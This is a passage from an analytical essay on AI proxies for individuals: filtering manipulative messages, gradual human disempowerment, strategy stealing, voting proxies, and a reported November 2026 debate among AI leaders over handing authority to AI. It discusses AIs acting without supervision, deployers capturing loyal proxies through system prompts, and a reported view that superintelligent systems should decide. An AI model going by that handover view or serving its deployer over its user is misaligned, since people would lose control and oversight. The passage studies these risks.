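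He gave a more precise version for a simple case. Let X be the conclusion Ruth would reach by some ideal process of reflection, X′ the conclusion she actually reaches, and X″ her AI's best estimate of X after seeing X′. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to distort X″ as well. If Ruth's AI knows everything the attacker knows, including that he sent the message, the attacker can't push X″ in any direction he can predict, because the AI would have predicted the push and allowed for it.

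For example, Ruth is 40% confident that her city should ban cars from the centre. A stranger sends her an essay that raises every reader's confidence by 20 points, whether or not the ban is a good idea. Her confidence rises to 60%. Her AI accounts for the essay's effect, so it still estimates her considered view at 40%.

Ruth might object that she has changed her mind and her AI is ignoring her. Christiano acknowledged a similar concern, since the simple case treats her judgement as evidence about X, and he thought real deference to a person would be quite different. He also pointed out that nobody has defined the ideal process, and that an attacker may know things about other people that Ruth's AI doesn't.

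### When manipulation looks like honest argument

Dai replied that he meant a subtler attack. The attacker's AI would imitate a normal human conversation about philosophy, choosing every message to lead Christiano to a particular conclusion. That conclusion might be false without Christiano or his filter being able to tell. To tell, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning lead to true answers in philosophy, and nobody has worked that out.

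Christiano considered an attacker who thinks of several natural things to say and always sends the one that best promotes his conclusion. Suppose the attacker's AI drafts four replies to Ruth about the car ban, each with an even chance of making her favour it. Sending one at random would push her towards the ban half the time, while sending the best of the four would do so about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Any single reply looks innocent. But over ten replies, the random sender would push her towards the ban every time in about one in 1,000 conversations, and the attacker in about half of his. A filter that counts how often the replies favour the ban could therefore flag the conversation as suspicious.

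But a sincere person with good reasons for a car ban would also push Ruth the same way every time. Christiano conceded that the filter may be able to tell which of two messages favours the ban more, but not whether the messages favour it surprisingly often or good reasoning supports the ban. To tell, it would need the drafts that the attacker threw away. He thought this problem arises only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and Ruth and her AI don't, or when she has reasons to defer to a discussion that includes other people.

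That exception seems large. People usually discuss moral questions with others because they expect to learn something they couldn't have worked out alone. Christiano's argument is more convincing for the bicycle sale, where Ruth's AI can check a fact by looking for evidence of a rival buyer. The argument also assumes that her filter is as capable as the attacker's AI. In Microsoft's simulated market, some models were much easier to fool than others, so people with cheap filters might have much less protection.

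Dai also considered a filter based on the speaker. Christiano's AI could model what Dai would naturally say and treat anything far outside that as a sign that somebody had manipulated him. But people do change their minds. If Dai came to an unexpected conclusion and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that the message would make Christiano's filter more likely to flag him as manipulated and block him, and he might then say nothing.

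Dai feared that if many people had such filters, moral and philosophical progress would depend more on what the filters predict and let through than on what human brains work out. For example, a filter with an accurate model of a typical English merchant in 1750 would have flagged it as very suspicious if he had begun to argue against the slave trade. Even an accurate model of people's current beliefs is therefore a poor guide to which conclusions they should be free to reach.

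He thought that early mistakes could become permanent. To correct a bad filter, people would have to discuss what is wrong with it, but each person's filter might treat the other person's proposals as tampering, because it could not tell an honest improvement from an attack.

Christiano answered that he preferred to judge the likely effects of what someone says, and wasn't imagining a filter that models the speaker. More broadly, he replied that most moral reflection could wait until after the period of rapid technological change he was describing. Until then, people could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good, and rely on carefully chosen sources. He was more worried that people might not wait. They might keep arguing on the internet and tell their AIs not to protect them from the result.

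Some people may be unable to wait. People have to vote, bring up children and decide what to let AI do, all of which involve moral questions. Somebody also has to choose the trusted sources, and a person's choice of sources can determine many of her later opinions.

A gentler filter would attach warnings to suspicious messages instead of blocking them, an option Christiano also mentioned. Ruth could still read the essay on cars, with a note that it moves most readers by 20 points. She could also audit the filter by reading a random sample of the messages it marked. This is probably enough for offers on a bicycle. It may not be enough for the attack Dai described, because reading the message is what manipulates her. She would then have to decide whether the warning was right using judgement that the message had changed. She could ask for a description of the argument instead, but she would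 be relying on the filter to write it.

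## Whether a loyal proxy for everyone would keep people in control

Suppose Ruth's proxy knows what she wants, asks her when it should, takes no commissions and answers to an honest reviewer, and everyone else has one just as good. Whether having such capable representatives would keep people in charge of their societies depends on how they would lose control.

### Losing influence without a rebellion

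*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for people to lose control even if no AI turns against them. Governments and economies serve people fairly well at present because people influence them both explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, by supplying the work and thought these systems can't run without.

Suppose Ruth does the payroll at city hall. If the council ordered something outrageous, she and the other clerks could object, stall or call a newspaper, and the council couldn't do without them. Taxes on wages like Ruth's also fund the council, so it has a reason to keep people like her healthy and employed. Once AI does the payroll and most of the tax comes from companies that own AI, Ruth can still vote, but the council no longer needs her work and has less reason to listen to her or look after people like her.

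This can happen without anyone intending it. A manager has a good reason to replace clerks with cheaper software, and a company that refuses may lose its customers to competitors. The systems also affect each other. For example, companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for rules that make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave people without enough resources even to feed themselves.

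In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) focus on incentives. Their title alludes to the resource curse, in which a government that lives on oil revenue has little reason to invest in its people. They expect capital and control over AI to become far more important than human workers, though they think people can still prevent the worst. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep some influence.

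### The proposed remedy

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the problem would be mostly solved if everyone had a capable AI representative loyal to them. The representative would advise its principal and act for her. For example, it could invest her savings as well as a bank invests its own money, or warn her that a company's shareholders were losing control of it. People would need these representatives early, because the representatives' job is to help them use the power they already have.

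Greenblatt wrote the post in about an hour and a half, and he offers representatives as an answer to this particular worry, which isn't the AI risk that concerns him most. Kulveit and colleagues recommend something similar in their own paper, so the disagreement is about how much it would achieve. The argument seems to need five premises:

1. People lose influence because they lack the skill and attention to use the power they have.
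2. A loyal proxy supplies both.
3. The proxies of individuals, companies and states are roughly equal.
4. People still hold something to bargain with.
5. Nobody captures the system that provides the proxies.

Premise 1 is right about votes and money but wrong about work. Ruth's pension fund may own shares in 3,000 companies, and she has never thought about how it votes at their meetings. A proxy could read all the papers and tell the fund what she would want. But if the council stops needing its clerks, it won't be because they weren't paying attention, and a proxy can't make the council need them again.

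A long comment under Greenblatt's post disputes premise 2, arguing that as long as skill in using AI matters, corporate legal teams and government departments will get more out of it than a tired worker with no interest in abstract battles. The worker will already have lost by the time the user's skill stops mattering, because AI that good will also be good enough to replace the worker.

This objection assumes that AI can't make up for a user's lack of skill until it can also replace her at work, which may be false. Muse and Instinct already haggle for people who still have jobs. In Project Swap, a stronger model helped far more than tougher instructions did. But Project Swap involved trading books, which is a poor guide to a fight over tax law, where a company can pay people to work on the issue full time.

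### Unequal proxies

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks whether companies and states would have AI representatives too. He finds it hard to imagine that Ruth would get one and the United States government wouldn't. If people, companies and states all have them, those that spend more on computing power will have cleverer ones.

Companies can already hire better lawyers than Ruth can, and Kulveit thinks AI makes this worse. Human lawyers have the same kind of brain as Ruth, and even the richest company can't hire anyone cleverer than the cleverest person alive, so an individual can sometimes outwit it. If both sides rely on AI, the company can buy far more intelligence than Ruth can.

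Giving people models as capable as the companies' wouldn't be enough either, because a company's AIs can share everything they know and pursue one plan, while the proxies of Ruth and her neighbours have different goals and must negotiate every joint step. One commenter on Kulveit's post replies that people's proxies would also coordinate much better than people do, at least when the people they represent share values. Another asks why companies would end up doing things that are catastrophic for their own shareholders, who are people too, though this should reassure people who own many shares more than people who own none.

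Small differences between proxies would add up. Suppose individuals start with 60% of all influence and institutions with 40%, and better AI makes the institutions' influence grow 5% a year faster. Individuals' share would fall below half after nine years and to about 36% after 20. They might not realise why, since people in Project Deal apparently didn't notice that a weaker model had got them worse prices.

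Kulveit says nobody has a good theory of how differences in intelligence affect the bargains that AIs reach. So far, bargaining experiments have compared models that are much closer in ability than a free assistant and a government's best system might be.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

Greenblatt expects people with good proxies to keep their share of influence by "strategy stealing". The term comes from the mathematics of games. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second, because an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then win, which is impossible.

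*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano 2019) applies the idea to AI. Suppose AIs with their own aims control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%, divided into 99 groups with 1% each. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AIs, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AIs, and people should keep 99%. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. The argument assumes that for any strategy the AIs could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could use an equivalent one.

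If this holds for proxies, Ruth has little to fear from an investment fund's AI. When the fund's AI finds a better way to invest, her proxy can invest her savings the same way.

The exception that most concerned Christiano was alignment. If engineers can build an AI that is very good at gaining power but can't make an equally good one pursue Ruth's goals, she can't copy its strategy. A loyal and equally capable proxy removes this exception, but others remain:

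- *Understanding.* Ruth may want to understand a plan before her proxy carries it out. An AI that answers to nobody can use plans too complicated for any person to follow. To keep up, Ruth might have to approve things she doesn't understand.
- *Caution.* People who let their AIs act with less supervision may pull ahead of people who are careful.
- *Living costs.* An AI or a company can reinvest nearly everything it earns. If Ruth has to spend 5% of her savings on rent every year, her share shrinks much as it would with a worse proxy.
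- *Scale.* Some strategies need a lot of money. A commenter under Kulveit's post cites *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, by the economist Thomas Piketty, for the claim that larger fortunes can grow faster. Ruth's proxy can't buy a power station with $900.

Even without these exceptions, strategy stealing only preserves the share someone starts with. If Ruth owns nothing and nobody needs her work, a proxy that copies every strategy perfectly will still leave her with nothing.

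### People with nothing left to trade

In the long comment under Greenblatt's post, a reader asks what a representative is supposed to do for a menial worker whom robots outperform at everything. The worker has no resources to bargain with, however clever the representative is. The reader wonders whether the AIs would organise people to march on data centres and seize them.

One answer is that people without jobs can still have votes, savings and legal rights. Greenblatt wants people to negotiate while they still have power, perhaps on the advice of their AIs. Suppose 7 million of a country's 10 million voters expect to lose their jobs. They could vote now for a public fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays everyone a dividend. The dividend would give them an income to protect, and money to pay for their proxies, after they lost their wages.

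But a vote matters only while the people who run the state respect the result. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens partly because states needed them. Premise 4 is therefore true for most people in democracies today, but it may not stay true. So a proxy that arrives in time to help win the public fund is much more valuable than a better one that arrives later.

Another reply under Kulveit's post compares people to pets, which depend on their owners for almost everything and often live well. If the AIs of companies and states all cared about human welfare for its own sake, people might be fine without power. That could be true, but it would not mean that proxies had kept people in control.

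Another reason for doubt, according to Kulveit, is that economic remedies ignore where people's preferences come from. If AI produces most of the songs, news and friendly conversation in Ruth's life, it will influence what she wants. Her proxy could then be perfectly loyal to wishes she would never have had otherwise. A filter on what reaches her might help, but it would influence her too.

### Who would provide the proxies

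Somebody has to train all these proxies to be loyal and pay for the computers they run on, including for people with no income. The long comment argues that powerful groups would try to take over any central system that did this, because it would be the greatest threat to them. A government could require every proxy to obey the law before its principal, and then rewrite the law. A deployer could do something similar by adding a line to the system prompt.

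Another commenter under Greenblatt's post objects that the powerful aren't a single group. They compete with each other and need allies to pass laws, so some would try to corrupt the system while others defended it. This is a reason to expect a struggle over the system rather than its quick defeat, but it doesn't show which side would win.

Greenblatt's own safeguard is to avoid having one provider. He would require AI companies to let outside firms retrain their models in depth. Third parties would inspect how a company gave this access, or hold secure copies of the models. Many firms could then sell versions of the same model and compete to make theirs the most loyal to its user. The AI company would still earn money, but its terms of service couldn't give it much control. Some safeguard would still have to stop people from using the models to make biological weapons.

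In the comments, Laine calls this a great idea and says he expects real loyalty to a user to require training, not just written instructions. Another commenter doubts that retraining would add much, because most people's useful personal data would fit into the text a model reads. This commenter also points out that retraining would not stop AI companies from keeping more advanced models for themselves.

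That problem has become more pressing. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of leading AI companies consider certain models too powerful ever to release. Withholding a dangerous model may well be right, but if the company still uses it, the company has a representative that nobody else can match. In this case, the safety measure conflicts with premise 3.

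A loyal proxy also needs a way to reach the institutions that make decisions about its principal. If a bank's AI refuses Ruth a loan in half a second, her proxy may only be able to write a letter. *Rise of the KnowMeBots* (2025), a law paper, argues for technical connections that would let people's own AIs influence the decisions of institutions' AIs.

Kulveit concludes that people need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens, and that loyal proxies would help but couldn't replace it. This seems right, but such a commitment would be hard to get. He and his colleagues worry in part about a state that no longer needs its citizens, so people would have to secure the commitment before they lost the means to enforce it.

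### Proxies in politics

If people's influence increasingly depends on the state, they may want their proxies to take part in politics. A proxy could advise Ruth on how to vote, lobby the council for her, deliberate with other people's proxies, or vote in her place. The final decision clearly stays with her only when the proxy just advises.

Ruth's adviser could still have most of the real authority. An interview by Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast discusses a future in which AI is people's closest confidant and tells them whom to vote for. Many people don't have strong political views, and they may come to trust the adviser more over the years. In Anthropic's trial, analysts mostly went along with their AI's choice, which suggests how much people might defer to an adviser. As a precaution, the adviser could ask Ruth what she thinks before it says anything about the candidates.

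If AI proxies wrote to the council for people, the council could still learn what people want, but not how much they want it. When a letter takes an hour to write, 500 letters about a bus route show that 500 people each cared enough to spend an hour on it. If proxies send the letters, they may show only that 500 people once ticked a box.

Voting raises the problem of accuracy. Suppose 52% of voters support a proposal, and each proxy predicts its principal's view correctly 75% of the time. If the mistakes are equally common on both sides, the proposal gets

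0.52 × 0.75 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 0.51,

so it still passes, by a smaller margin. Now suppose the model leans slightly against the proposal, and is wrong about 30% of supporters but only 20% of opponents. Its overall accuracy is still about 75%, but the proposal gets

0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.46,

and fails. A shared bias too small for Ruth to notice in her own proxy can reverse a national vote. A proxy that kept a record of her vote would also weaken the secret ballot, because she could show the record to someone who had offered to pay for it.

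A comment under Greenblatt's post predicts that proxies loyal only to their own principals would create vast coordination problems. As a remedy, a commenter under Kulveit's post proposes that the government give every citizen an equally powerful AI with values the citizen can set. The AIs would debate under fixed rules, in a parliament as large as the population. This would prevent rich people from buying cleverer representatives, but premise 5 would depend entirely on the government, which would run the whole system.

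Jarrett and colleagues only simulated debates with substitutes, but a candidate in the 2024 British general election tried something close to part of this idea. Steve Endacott, a businessman, stood for Parliament in Brighton as "AI Steve". An AI version of him discussed policy with residents, and he promised to be guided by their views if he won. He got 179 votes. AI Steve would have been one representative for a whole constituency, not a proxy for each voter, and the low vote count is better evidence of its appeal than of how well it would have worked.

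### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should hand over to AI. On November 22 Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said earlier that month that offering to cure cancer in exchange for all future control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

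On November 25, however, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They reason that once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical. They usually give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if the cars are safer. Critics told Mills that this is a slippery slope.

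An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often argued for human control, and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, told Mills that the view is extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them like it. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Ball describes his team's task as working out how a free society should change to preserve individual rights and agency.

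Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he distinguishes AI governing society from AI completing a task from beginning to end. He thinks AI should remain subject to democratic processes and compares the question to old arguments about autocracy. A single ruler might decide faster, but that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

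Amodei has mixed views on automating tasks. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) lists his examples: driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. Automating these could save lives, but he accepts that companies may need to slow or stop some uses to give people time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, according to Mills' follow-up report, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans.

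Altman and Amodei have stated nearly identical positions on governing. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei used the same words about handing over governance. But The Straits Times notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks in his post. In February he had said that people will want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", although he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people, which seems closer to governing than to driving a car.

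His distinction is clear in simple cases. A car that takes Ruth to the station is completing a task, because she chose the station, whereas an AI that decides which towns get a station is governing. The distinction would be harder to apply if a city used one AI to assess benefit claims, another to plan bus routes and a third to draft the budget, while the council signed whatever they produced. Each AI would be completing a task, and the council would keep its formal authority, but the AIs would be making most of the decisions. A proxy that votes on Ruth's behalf is just as hard to classify, since it completes a task for her and helps to govern her neighbours.

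The line is also hard to draw in AI research. Amodei wrote that he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, but he didn't say how much autonomy would be too much. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and each new version speeds up the development of the next.
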